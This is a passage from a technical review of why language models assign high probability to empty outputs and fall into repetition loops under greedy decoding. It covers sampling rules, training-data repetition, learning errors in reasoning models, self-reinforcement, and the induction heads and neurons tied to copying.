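| Guanaco | Instructions | 7.7% |

When LLaMA's mode (its most probable output) was not empty, the instruction was usually a factual question with one answer. For Alpaca and Guanaco, the instructions with an empty mode were mostly open-ended. As Chinese sentences got longer, MarianMT gave the empty translation a lower probability, but it was the mode more often because the probability of a full translation fell faster.

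This pattern fits Yoshida and colleagues' account, and they take it as support, but it would look the same if the small probability of an empty output came from a mistake in the model. Telling the two explanations apart would require counting the empty outputs in the training data. The story model comes closest to such a test because its training stories were clean, and it still gave the empty ending a probability of 4 or 5 in 10,000. Yoshida and colleagues attribute this to model error, probably left over from GPT-2's original training.

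If the only problem is that junk is more probable than good text, then excluding the junk should leave a good output as the most probable. For the translation and story models, Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable output of each exact length up to 12 tokens. Once the length allowed a complete sentence, the results were nearly always fluent and relevant. For a Chinese headline about a bombing, the most probable translation of any length was empty, with a log-probability of −7.91. The most probable 12-token translation was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", at −9.60.

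This is good evidence about empty outputs, but 12 tokens leave almost no room for a loop. When Zhang and colleagues compared continuations of exactly 30 tokens, some of the most probable ones copied the prompt, so fixing the length does not always prevent repetition. Exact search at a fixed length required too much computation for LLaMA-7B, so Yoshida and colleagues guided an ordinary beam search with a classifier that estimated whether a partial answer would lead to a good one. Human raters preferred the guided answers for 55 per cent of prompts and the unguided ones for 30.5 per cent. But the classifier was trained on scores from a model of human preferences, so it may have improved the answers as well as removed junk. The experiment therefore can't show that LLaMA's own most probable answer is good once the junk is excluded.

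### Whether people avoid the obvious

Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the most likely text is not typical because of the nature of human language itself. The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as cooperative, with people trying to be informative and not stating what everyone already knows. A writer who follows this principle won't make every word as predictable as possible. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that models trained to predict one word at a time have trouble capturing this, and that making them larger won't help.

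The conjecture would explain why predictable writing is dull. The coin example can't, because people don't mind if a sequence of heads is dull. Aboulalaâ also separates the probabilistic reason that sampling almost never produces the mode from the reason readers wouldn't want it, which is that a fully predictable text carries almost no information. But how much information a text carries depends on who is predicting it. An answer can be predictable to a model and still be new to the person who asked, which may be why very probable solutions to mathematics problems are often useful.

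Holtzman and colleagues' conjecture has trouble explaining loops. A model that multiplies next-token probabilities can represent any distribution over texts, including one in which nobody states the obvious for 200 words. If people really avoid such text, a perfect model would give it a very low probability. The habit that Grice described would then make loops *less* probable, so a model that ranks them highest must have failed to learn the habit or learned from documents whose writers ignored it. The conjecture is therefore partly a claim about model error, with a guess that more training of the same kind won't correct it.

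### Sampling tokens of average surprise

Meister and colleagues turned a related idea into a decoding rule. Research on language processing suggests that speakers avoid words that carry either a lot of information or very little. Meister and colleagues propose that each token's surprise should be close to the entropy of the distribution it came from. They call a text locally typical if this holds at every token, which is stricter than requiring it on average.

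In human text from three tasks, the gap between each word's surprise and the model's entropy clustered around zero. That center is weak evidence for a human preference, because the average gap would also be zero if writers drew words at random from the model's distribution. The large number of individual words with a small gap is stronger evidence.

Locally typical sampling is a form of truncation. At each step it chooses the set C of tokens that solves

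minimize Σ | H + ln p(v) |, subject to Σ p(v) ≥ τ

where both sums run over the tokens v in C, p(v) is a token's probability and H is the entropy of the current distribution. In practice, the rule sorts the tokens by how far their surprise is from the entropy, keeps the closest ones until their probabilities add up to τ, and samples from those.

In the ferry example, the entropy is 1.25. The surprise of "wind" (1.39) is closest to that, followed by "fog" (0.69) and "tide" (1.83). With τ = 0.9, the rule keeps these three, just as top-p does. With τ = 0.2, it keeps only "wind" and removes "fog", the most probable token, which a rule that cuts only the improbable end of the distribution cannot do.

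In a test on story writing with a version of GPT-2 Large, locally typical sampling with τ = 0.2 got the highest average human rating, 4.15 out of 5. But most of the other sampling rules scored 4.13, and the standard error was 0.02, so the difference is too small to show that it was better. Human text scored 0.28 on a measure of repetition. Locally typical sampling scored 0.30 or 0.31, depending on its setting, and the two top-p settings scored 0.30 and 0.35, so the best results of the two methods were tied.

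The rule also can't reliably stop a loop that has already started. If the loop's next token has a probability of 0.99, the entropy is close to zero, and that token's surprise is the closest match to it. Meister and colleagues note that near-certain tokens remain allowed when the entropy is low. In *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) object that the rule can delete the most probable words and that it cuts too many reasonable alternatives when the entropy is low. *Advancing Decoding Strategies* (2025) describes a later variant with separate lower and upper limits around the entropy.

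There is a puzzle in using typicality this way, because pure sampling already produces typical texts. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, answer that it produces texts typical of the model, which may not be typical of human language. Suppose the model's average error, measured as the extra surprise it has on human text, is at most ε per token. For texts of T tokens and a vocabulary of M, they cite a bound on the difference between the model's total surprise on human text and on its own:

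difference ≤ √(2ε(T + 1)) × (T ln M + ln(1/ε))

With ε = 0.01, T = 200 and M = 50,000, the right-hand side is about 4,300 nats, twice the largest entropy that a 200-token text can have. A small error per token therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's own text will have the right entropy. The bound doesn't imply that the entropy will be wrong either, but it was for GPT-2, whose pure samples were clearly more surprising than human writing.

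Ahmed and Singh correct this by looking ahead. They multiply each token's probability by exp(−α × the expected entropy of the next few tokens), and choose α so that the expected entropy matches that of real text. In their tests, other language models judged the resulting stories and summaries better than those from top-p, top-k and min-p. But because α is the same for every token, the correction always favors lower expected entropy or always favors higher, so it can steer away from text that is about to become gibberish or text that is about to repeat, but not both.

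### What a perfect model would still get wrong

Even a perfect model of human text would have a mode that is more predictable than its samples, and a perfect model of slightly dirty data could have an error page or an empty document as its mode. Where the data are clean, as with the stories, an empty mode does indicate an error in the model's probabilities, though the error can be very small. Hewitt and colleagues describe a language model as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one, which gives every token a little probability in case it turns up. If the uniform part has a weight of 0.2 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each token gets an extra 4 × 10⁻⁶. That much extra probability on the end marker can make the empty text more probable than any long one.

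An error that flattens the distribution can't produce loops, because a loop needs one token to be far more probable than the rest. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) traces another kind of error to the architecture of language models, which makes it harder for them to represent distributions with many possible continuations. This could distort the probabilities where writing is most open-ended, but it doesn't by itself explain why a repeated phrase would become more probable.

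Junk in the data could explain some loops. Suppose that one web document in a million repeats its opening sentence to the end, and that the prompt is an opening sentence. A perfect model gives the endless repetition a probability of about 10⁻⁶, far above that of any ordinary long continuation, so exact search would return a loop. This would not make greedy decoding loop, because the repetition has only a one-in-a-million chance at the first token after the prompt, and an ordinary word is more probable. Yet nearly three-quarters of GPT-2's greedy passages ended in a loop. The repeated token must have become the most probable one at each step of the loop, which requires either much more repetition in the data or a model that has learned to overestimate how often text repeats.

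The coin example doesn't explain why repetition makes further repetition more likely, because the probability of heads is still 0.6 after 50 heads in a row. Holtzman and colleagues found that in GPT-2, the probability of a phrase rises with each repetition, for most of the phrases they tried, including randomly sampled ones. Meister and colleagues suggest that this happens because a repeated phrase conveys less information each time. But they measure information by the negative logarithm of probability, so this describes the rise without explaining it. The rise isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who has read the same line ten times should expect an eleventh, since most texts that repeat a line that often are song lyrics, lists or broken web pages. It is less clear how much the probability should rise after the first copy or two.

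## Where the first repetitions come from

GPT-2 gives a phrase a higher probability after each repetition, which helps explain why a loop continues. This increase doesn't explain how a loop begins, because the text contains only one copy of the phrase before the first repetition. Greedy decoding can start a loop only when words already in the text become the most probable continuation of a passage that hasn't yet repeated anything.

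Researchers have offered three explanations for the first repetitions: the structure of language leads back to the same words, models learn to repeat from their training text, and a model returns to earlier text when it hasn't learned what should come next. Most experiments measure repetition in finished outputs, so a change that stops loops from continuing looks the same as one that stops them from starting.

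### Words that many others lead to

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, studied a very simple generator in which each word depends only on the word before it, known as a Markov chain. Its probabilities form a table B, where the entry in row i and column j is the probability that word j follows word i. They define the average repetition probability as

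R = Σ tr(B²ᵏ) / (ζn)ᵏ, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here n is the vocabulary size and ζ is the share of entries in B that are above zero, so ζn is the average number of words that can follow a given word. The diagonal entries of B²ᵏ are the probabilities of being back at the same word after 2k steps, the length of two rounds of a k-word loop. The trace, tr, is the sum of these entries. Dividing by (ζn)ᵏ accounts for the number of routes that k steps can take, since the second round is unlikely to match the first when there are many routes.

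Under greedy decoding every word has exactly one successor, so ζn is 1 and R is infinite if the chain contains a cycle. Once the chain returns to a word, the same words must follow it again, and because the vocabulary is finite, the text has to end or loop. A made-up language with random word order would behave the same way, so this case doesn't show that human language causes the repetition.

For the general case, Fu and colleagues point to words with high inflow. The inflow of word j is the sum of P(j | i) over every word i that can come before it. Frequency is the same sum with each term weighted by how common word i is. If "in" follows each of a thousand rare words half the time, those words add 500 to its inflow but very little to its frequency. Under a technical condition on B, they prove that

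R ≤ ‖B²‖ / min [ζn − ½(outflow + inflow)]

The numerator measures the size of B², and the minimum is over all words. Outflow and inflow are a word's row and column sums in B², so they cover two steps. A word with a large inflow makes the denominator smaller and the bound higher. Fu and colleagues conclude that human language itself causes repetition, because too many words are followed by the same few words.

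This is an upper bound, so a higher value allows more repetition but doesn't imply it. The step from Markov chains to real language models is also weak, because it assumes that a real model's table at each step differs from B only by independent random noise that averages zero. A transformer's predictions differ from B systematically, because they depend on the earlier text. Guan and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, also object that the bounds are difficult to extend to general language models.

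Fu and colleagues tested the idea by merging pairs such as "involved in" into single vocabulary items before training, which lowers the inflow of the second word. In a language model trained on Wikipedia articles, repeated snippets made up 91.7 per cent of greedy text, 36.8 per cent with top-p sampling, and 28.6 per cent with merged pairs and sampling. Human raters scored the three almost equally for repetition, at 3.34, 3.38 and 3.40, where higher is better. Vera Zúñiga (2026) later compared existing models in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* and found evidence against inflow as the cause. The tokens on which greedy paths most often ended had unusually high inflow for their frequency in only one of 13 models.

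### Repetition in the training text

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Repetition In Repetition Out* that models learn to repeat from ordinary text. People repeat themselves in writing for good reasons. For example, an article about army uniforms may mention that one rank of general "wore two rows of nine buttons" and then use nearly the same words for another rank.

Their measure, rep-2, is the share of a text's two-word sequences that are repeats:

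rep-2 = 1 − (distinct two-word sequences) / (all two-word sequences)

They used five collections of text, including Wikipedia articles, web pages and court opinions. They sorted the texts in each collection by rep-2, cut the sorted list into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a separate GPT-2 on each part. Within each collection, models trained on more repetitive text also produced more repetitive text under greedy decoding. The repetition rate in the output was more than ten times the rate in the training text.

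Sorting texts by repetition also sorts them by subject and style, so this correlation doesn't isolate the cause. Models trained on different collections also repeated to different degrees even when their training texts had the same rep-2. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second test that left the text unchanged. Their method, repetition dropout, randomly selects repeated word sequences during training and hides them from attention, the mechanism through which a transformer uses earlier tokens. The model still has to predict every word, but often without access to the earlier copies. As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

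| Training | Rep-2, Wikipedia | Rep-2, court opinions | Rep-2, web pages | Perplexity, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.05% | 51.74% | 73.96% | 21.98 |
| Random tokens hidden | 38.33% | 38.82% | 63.43% | 23.50 |
| Repeated sequences hidden | 9.78% | 10.15% | 25.24% | 28.26 |
| *Human text* | 3.56% | 2.77% | 4.53% | |

Hiding the repeated sequences had a far larger effect than hiding random tokens, but it also made the model worse at predicting real text. Li and colleagues looked at 300 repeated word pairs to find out why. Nearly half were grammatical, and the rest were divided about evenly between words tied to the topic and fixed expressions such as "pair of". Hiding the earlier copy clearly lowered the model's probability for the topic words but not for the others. The first repetition may therefore arise because real texts return to their subject, and a model that has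 learned this gives the subject's words a higher probability once they have appeared.

However, the dropout test may be better evidence about how loops continue than about how they start. Models trained with it still repeated some phrases inappropriately but didn't fall into endless loops. We would expect this if the method mainly weakened the models' ability to copy from earlier text and left some first repetitions in place.

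Li and colleagues also claim that their explanation accounts for the competing ones. To test the inflow account, they merged different sets of high-inflow pairs in the Wikipedia data. Merging all of them, which affected 31.1 per cent of the words, lowered rep-2 from 47.05 to 41.91 per cent. Merging only the pairs that were also repeated affected 8.1 per cent of the words and lowered rep-2 almost as much, to 43.62 per cent. Merging the same number of random high-inflow pairs raised it to 52.41 per cent. The improvement therefore came mostly from merging the repeated pairs, and it was small even in the best case.

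The claim about the training objective has less support. Other researchers had blamed the usual likelihood objective and proposed penalizing words that already appear in the context. One such method lowered rep-2 to 12.49 per cent. Restricting the penalty to repeated words gave 17.53 per cent, and applying it to an equally large random set of words gave 22.97 per cent. Penalizing repeated words worked better, but penalizing the random set still achieved about 70 per cent of the full method's reduction.

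Guan and Huang changed the training text more directly. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on three sets of 20,000 examples from Wikipedia and counted how many greedy continuations ended in loops. After training on the original articles, 60.42 per cent did. When each example consisted of 30 unrelated sentences, the rate rose to 96.04 per cent. When they chose the sentences so that any five in a row shared at most one token, usually the full stop, it fell to 1.67 per cent.

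The rise to 96 per cent is difficult to explain by inflow. Shuffling sentences hardly changes which words follow which within a sentence, so the Markov table should be nearly the same. The rise does fit the training-data account, because the shuffled examples contained more repetition. In them, 32.05 per cent of tokens had appeared within the previous 128 tokens, against 12.52 per cent in the original articles. But the shuffled text also had no topic that continued from one sentence to the next. Guan and Huang suggest that models loop because they rarely learn how to continue without repetition beyond a single sentence.

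The same explanation fits a larger model. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on pairs of instructions and responses. Without this training, the rep-2 of its output was 47.79 per cent. This fell to 15.08 per cent after training on a standard instruction set whose rep-2 was 5.54 per cent. It rose to 54.10 per cent after training on instruction data built from Wikipedia, whose rep-2 was 10.31 per cent.

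The amount of repetition in the data doesn't explain why the same model repeats itself on some prompts and not on others. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens that included book extracts, each repeated between 1 and 128 times. They then asked the models to continue the extracts. The output was varied and coherent for extracts that had appeared often, but tended to be repetitive for those that had appeared rarely. It also got worse when the prompt began partway through an extract. Xu and colleagues infer that failing to retrieve memorized text can cause repetition.

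Part of this result is built into the test, because a model that recites a book is producing human writing. In one exception, a model trained only on the books stopped reciting them when the prompt began further in, yet its output stayed coherent. Failing to recall a text therefore doesn't always lead to repetition, but the study suggests looking at what a model has failed to learn as well as what it has copied.

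### Steps that are hard to learn

Guan and Huang also trained GPT-2 on 1,000 Wikipedia passages to see what a model learns first. Early in training, at about 90 per cent of positions, the model's most probable next token was one that had already appeared in the text, even when people had written that text. The model improved faster at predicting repeated tokens than new ones.

They conclude that models learn simple repetitive patterns first. But their measure counts any token that has appeared before, including "the" and the comma, so a model that had learned only which tokens are common would score high without learning to copy phrases. The finding still helps explain how loops start, because an undertrained model will tend to choose tokens it has already used.

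Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, trace loops to errors in learning of a more specific kind. They studied reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school contest. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens occurred at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, all the reasoning models they tested looped:

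| Model | Parameters | Responses that loop |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 7 billion | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ | 32 billion | 4% |

Distillation means training a student model on text written by a teacher model. QwQ-32B is the teacher of both OpenThinker3 models, and the smaller student looped more than seven times as often as QwQ-32B. A student that learned the teacher's distribution perfectly would loop at the same rate, so the gap must come from errors in what the student learned. Looping fell as the temperature rose and largely disappeared at the higher settings, but the students' responses remained much longer than the teacher's.

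In one problem, twelve letters form six random pairs, and the task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last pair contains G. OpenThinker3-1.5B's response began sensibly but then kept restating that each pair is in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the response off just before the final loop and had both this student model and its teacher continue it greedily, five times each. The student looped every time, and the teacher never did. At a temperature of 0.7, another language model judged that only 1 of the student's 50 continuations contained a useful insight, compared with 34 of the teacher's.

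Pipis and colleagues explain this with a short proof. Suppose there are n equally common kinds of context, and each has its own correct next step. In every context, the training text takes the correct step with probability 1 − p and an easy step, such as restating a known fact, with probability p. The model can't tell the contexts apart, so it has to use the same probabilities in all of them: q₀ for the easy step and q₁ to qₙ for the others. Its average training loss is

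loss = −p ln q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) × (ln q₁ + … + ln qₙ)

The probabilities must add up to one. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one step to another can't lower the loss, which means that each step's weight in the formula, divided by its probability, must give the same number:

p / q₀ = ((1 − p)/n) / q₁ = … = ((1 − p)/n) / qₙ

Since the weights also add up to 1, that number is 1. The best choice is therefore q₀ = p, with (1 − p)/n for each of the other steps.

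If p is 0.3 and there are five candidates for the correct step, each gets 0.7/5 = 0.14, while the easy step keeps its 0.30. A model that had the context would give the correct step 0.70, and greedy decoding would choose it. Without the context, greedy decoding chooses the easy step, and if that step leads back to the same position, greedy decoding will choose it again. The easy step is the most probable whenever there are at least three candidates for the correct one. The model doesn't overestimate the easy step. Pure sampling would choose it 30 per cent of the time, as in the training text, but a temperature of 0.5 raises this to 48 per cent.

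To test the idea, Pipis and colleagues adapted a task from Bachmann and Nagarajan's *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024). A graph has several separate arms that meet at a root, and the model must find the path from the root to a goal at the end of one arm. Along an arm, each point has only one successor, which the model can read from the list of connections in the prompt, so only the choice of arm requires looking ahead. Teacher forcing makes the later steps easy because it supplies the correct path so far. Once the model has learned to read off the next point, training on those steps no longer helps it learn to choose the arm. Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish this failure from one in which small errors compound during generation, since here the model never learns to predict the next token accurately.

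In the adapted task, Pipis and colleagues trained a transformer with 85 million parameters on walks through graphs with five long arms. The walks move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and return to a starting point just before the root with probability 0.3. Under greedy decoding, the model mostly moved back and forth between the start and the root. It reached the goal only 5.48 per cent of the time, while picking an arm at random would succeed 20 per cent of the time. With shorter arms, the model learned to choose correctly and did not loop under greedy decoding.

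They also trained a model on walks that sometimes included a wrong arm. At a temperature of 1, it reached the goal 72.25 per cent of the time, but it needed 67.4 steps on average, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. A higher temperature breaks the loop without teaching the model which arm is right. The current version of the paper corrects a padding error that affected the earlier graph experiments but not the tests on existing models.

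A model can also loop when no step is hard. In another version of the task, the training walks choose an arm at random, follow it to the end, and start again if the goal isn't there. The correct probability for each arm is 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, and its top choice was the same on 80.46 per cent of consecutive visits to the root. Greedy decoding therefore kept returning to the same arms. It visited the most visited arm 11.84 times on average and found the goal in 44.43 per cent of cases. At every higher temperature tested, the model found the goal in about 99 per cent of cases.

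The second-ranked choice also stayed the same on 60.29 per cent of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding never takes the second-ranked choice, so the model's exposure to its own past choices can't fully explain the repetition. But the repetition may not require errors in learning. If all five arms had a probability of exactly 0.2 and the decoding rule always broke ties the same way, even a perfect model would take the same arm forever, because nothing changes the ranking between visits. When the training walks made each arm 0.1 less likely after its first visit, greedy decoding never revisited an arm and always found the goal.

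These experiments still leave a role for training data, because the easy step back is itself a kind of repetition that the model learned from its training text. Reasoning models learn from text full of backtracking and restatement, and Pipis and colleagues suggest that this is why several of them loop heavily while ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models hardly do. In their account, the model learns from the data how to go back to an earlier step, and errors in learning make going back the most probable step.

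### Whether larger models loop less

If the structure of language were the main cause, larger models should loop about as often as smaller ones, because the language is the same. If the main cause were repetition in the training data, the effect of size would be unclear, because a larger model could learn that repetition more accurately or learn more alternatives to it. If errors in learning are the cause, looping should decrease with model size and further training, except on tasks that remain hard.

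Li and colleagues found that repetition in Meta's OPT models fell sharply as the models grew to 6.7 billion parameters. After that the gains faded, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated a lot. The Pythia models offer a cleaner test because they come in many sizes but share their training data. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model 16,000 short openings of ordinary text, and 82 per cent of its greedy continuations fell into repetition.

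In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked Pythia models for 25 answers to factual questions that had at most 15, such as the colors of the Olympic rings. Smaller models tended to repeat earlier answers, while larger models more often invented new ones. When the 6.9-billion-parameter model had trained on only 2 to 4 billion tokens, it mainly repeated itself, and it did so less as training continued. This supports the learning account, because neither the language nor the source of the training text had changed. The study also shows that a model can repeat itself less without knowing more. Ivgi and colleagues see repetition as the simplest of several things a model does when it lacks the information it needs.

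The AIME results also fit the prediction, but *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports no significant relation between model size and looping on 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, such as long division and logical paradoxes. Among the Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the looping rate fell from 62.0 per cent at 7 billion parameters to 50.0 per cent at 32 billion. But in Alibaba's own Qwen3 series, it was 29.3 per cent at 8 billion and 30.7 per cent at 32 billion.

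One possible explanation is that size matters only when it makes the task easier. Duan and colleagues find that loops generally begin when the reasoning gets stuck, and problems chosen to trigger loops may leave large models stuck too. Pipis and colleagues compared easy and hard AIME problems, ranking the problems by each model's accuracy at a temperature of 0.8. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51 per cent of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13 per cent at the easiest, and most other models showed the same pattern.

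The exceptions were two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4, which looped more on easy problems. They often presented the answer and then endlessly repeated a sentence such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." The difficulty of the mathematics can't have started those loops, because the model had already solved the problem.

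## How a loop strengthens itself and when it cannot end

Self-reinforcement is the rise in a phrase's probability with each repetition. Holtzman and colleagues found it in GPT-2. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured it in *Learning to Break the Loop*, using a 750-million-parameter transformer they had trained on Wikipedia articles. Under greedy decoding, their model continued a passage about a lunar crater with "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" and then kept repeating that sentence. In the Wikipedia articles, only about 0.02 per cent of sentences repeat the one before.

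### A sentence repeated a hundred times

Xu and colleagues repeated a sentence 100 times, fed the result to the model instead of having it generate text, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. For example, with "I love oranges.", they could compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

The researchers repeated 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. In all three groups, more than 90 per cent of the tokens had a higher probability in the second copy than in the first. The average probability and the share of tokens that were the model's top choice then rose almost steadily with each copy until they levelled off.

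Sentences that started out more probable gained probability faster with repetition and leveled off at a higher value. Greedy decoding and beam search favor probable sentences, so they tend to produce those most likely to turn into loops. Xu and colleagues suggest that sampling helps partly because it produces less probable sentences, which reinforce themselves less.

The 90 per cent figure mostly shows that once a text has begun to repeat a sentence, the model assigns a higher probability to the rest of it. By the time the model predicts the second "oranges", the text already contains a second "I love". Only the sentence's opening token shows whether a repetition is likely to begin, and that token hardly affects the average. The figure therefore doesn't mean that a model will usually repeat a sentence it has just written. It also counts any increase in probability, however small. A random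 token whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand is still very unlikely to appear.

*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) extended the measurement to eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. English and Chinese sentences were repeated up to 200 times, and the paper reported the log-odds of the next token in the loop, ln(q / (1 − q)), where q is its probability. Differences between probabilities close to 1 are easier to see in log-odds. The typical log-odds climbed steeply over the first few copies in every model, then kept rising slowly in most. After 200 copies, they ranged from 6 in Llama-3.2-3B, a probability of 0.9975, to 18 in Gemma-2-9B, where all other tokens together have a chance of about 1 in 66 million.

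### Repetition as evidence

Pipis and colleagues showed that very little repetition in the training data is enough to produce this effect. They reused their graph task, in which a walk at the root either enters one of five arms or goes back to the start. This time, one in every thousand training examples was a walk that only went back and forth between the start and the root. They then generated 4,000 walks by greedy decoding and recorded the probability of going back at each visit to the root. This probability rose towards 1 as the loop continued, but stayed roughly constant in a model trained without the looping examples.

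A calculation with Bayes' rule shows why one example in a thousand can have such a large effect. In an ordinary training walk, the trip from the start to the root and back has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. In a looping example, its probability is 1. Each round trip therefore multiplies the odds that the text is a looping example by 1/0.21, or about 4.76. After k round trips,

odds of a looping example = (0.001 / 0.999) × 4.76ᵏ

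This gives a probability of about 10 per cent after three round trips, 71 per cent after five and 99.6 per cent after eight. A model that had learned the training data perfectly would become nearly certain of the loop in the same way.

Self-reinforcement can be a correct inference, but during generation the evidence is misleading because the decoding rule chose the repeated steps, perhaps because each was slightly more probable than the alternatives. A language model computes the same probabilities for a text whether a person or the model itself wrote it, so repetitions make further repetition more probable in both cases.

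Pipis and colleagues suggest that pretraining data have a similar effect in reasoning models, because a few documents repeat some text many times. Xu and colleagues found the effect even with random strings that no document contains, so the models must have learned a general way to copy rather than just remembered those particular documents.

### The circuit that copies

Researchers usually attribute this copying to induction heads. A transformer's attention mechanism has many parts called heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a pair of heads in different layers that together continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

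Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". In an early layer, one head adds to each position a record of the token just before it, so the position of "sat" records "cat". In a later layer, the induction head at the last token, the second "cat", attends to the earlier position with the matching record, which is "sat", and raises the score of "sat" as the next token. Once the text contains the second "sat", the same steps raise the score of "on". The two heads can reproduce a whole passage this way, one token at a time. Because they match tokens and not their meaning, they also work on random strings.

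A simplified calculation shows how more copies could strengthen the effect. A head divides a fixed amount of attention among the earlier tokens. Suppose that a matching token gets 20 times as much as any other, that the loop is 10 tokens long, and that 100 unrelated tokens come before it. After n copies there are n matching tokens and 9n + 100 others, so the matching ones receive

20n / (29n + 100)

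of the attention. That is 16 per cent after one copy, 41 per cent after five and 59 per cent after twenty, with a ceiling of 69 per cent. The measured probabilities also rise quickly and then level off, but many other mechanisms would give a curve of this shape.

Experiments that change the model provide better evidence. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) traced a difference between human and model predictions to particular attention heads in a middle layer. When they made those heads favor recent tokens, the model's predictions became much more like people's. *Induction Head Descaling*, a 2025 study summarized in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), argues that loops arise when induction heads dominate the output, suppressing the other heads, and the entropy collapses.

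A model's ability to learn a pattern from a few examples in the prompt depends on the same induction heads that researchers blame for loops, so removing them is not an easy cure. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B ten labeled examples and asked it to tell patterned letter sequences such as XHXH from random ones such as ZEWF. When they switched off three or more of the strongest induction heads, out of the model's 1,024 heads, its recall for patterned sequences fell by over 75 per cent.

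Repetition involves not only attention heads but also neurons, the individual units in a transformer's feed-forward layers. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models and compared each neuron's activity in the 30 tokens before the repetition began with that in the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons became much more active, and in Gemma-2B the strongest of these kept increasing their activity as the loop continued. Switching off such neurons at the start of a repetition reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25 per cent, or 35 per cent with the best settings.

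Activating the same neurons could start a loop. In one case, Gemma-2B was writing about kitchen sink drains. It finished its sentence and then copied sentences from before the intervention. Activating random neurons also led to a lot of repetition, though less, so some loops may come from a general disturbance of the model.

Doan and colleagues propose that induction heads detect a repeated pattern and then activate the repetition neurons, which make the model repeat it. This is plausible but unproven. Hiraoka and Inui compared the layers where the heads and the neurons were most common, and found that these partly coincided in Gemma-2B but showed no strong alignment in Pythia or LLaMA. At least 65 per cent of the looping texts still looped without the neurons.

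### Loops with different mechanisms

Mahaut and Franzon tested whether all loops come from the same mechanism. They had the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model generate identical loops from two kinds of prompts. "Natural" prompts were ordinary text that had led the model into a loop under greedy decoding. "Copying" prompts contained only the looping phrase, written twice.

The loop's tokens had a high probability from the start after a natural prompt, but after a copying prompt the probability began much lower and rose steeply with each repetition. This is partly because of how the researchers chose the prompts. They kept only natural prompts that led to loops, and where the loop started late, they extended the prompt up to that point, so the loop's tokens were the model's top choices from the beginning.

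The attention heads provide stronger evidence. Mahaut and Franzon estimated how much each head promoted the loop's next token over its strongest competitor. Two heads promoted the loop after both kinds of prompts, but after natural prompts they reached full strength only once the text contained two copies. One other head promoted the loop strongly only after natural prompts, and another only after copying prompts. Some heads counteracted the loop after copying prompts, and their number grew with each repetition, but none did so significantly after natural prompts.

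A likely explanation is that some other process produces the first copies in ordinary text and the copying circuit then starts copying too. But the researchers measured what the heads favored without switching any of them off, so they didn't establish which heads are necessary for the loop.

Training may also produce repetition that doesn't involve copying. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* studies a stage early in training when the loss temporarily stops falling. Models then produce very repetitive output, and their internal representations of different tokens become nearly parallel. When the representations at two positions are almost the same, the model's next-token predictions at those positions are similar too. The effect also appears early in the pretraining of Pythia and of OLMo, another family of open models. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* describes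 a related fallback in which attention collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks.

More repetition doesn't always make a loop more stable. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied why models asked to repeat a single word often stop and switch to unrelated text. Models normally give a very large share of their attention to the first token of the input, and long runs of one word disrupt the circuit responsible for this. A curve that rises over the first hundred copies therefore doesn't reliably predict what happens after many more.

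### The chance of another copy

Chen and Wang take the loop as given and ask whether it can still end. Their analysis rests on the fact that the text of a loop is known in advance for as long as the loop continues. Suppose the loop has L tokens, and let q₁ to q_L be the probabilities with which the decoding rule picks each of them during copy number j. The probability of completing that copy is

Q_j = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_L

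If the text already contains k copies, the probability of at least m more is

P(at least m more copies) = Q_k × Q_{k+1} × … × Q_{k+m−1}

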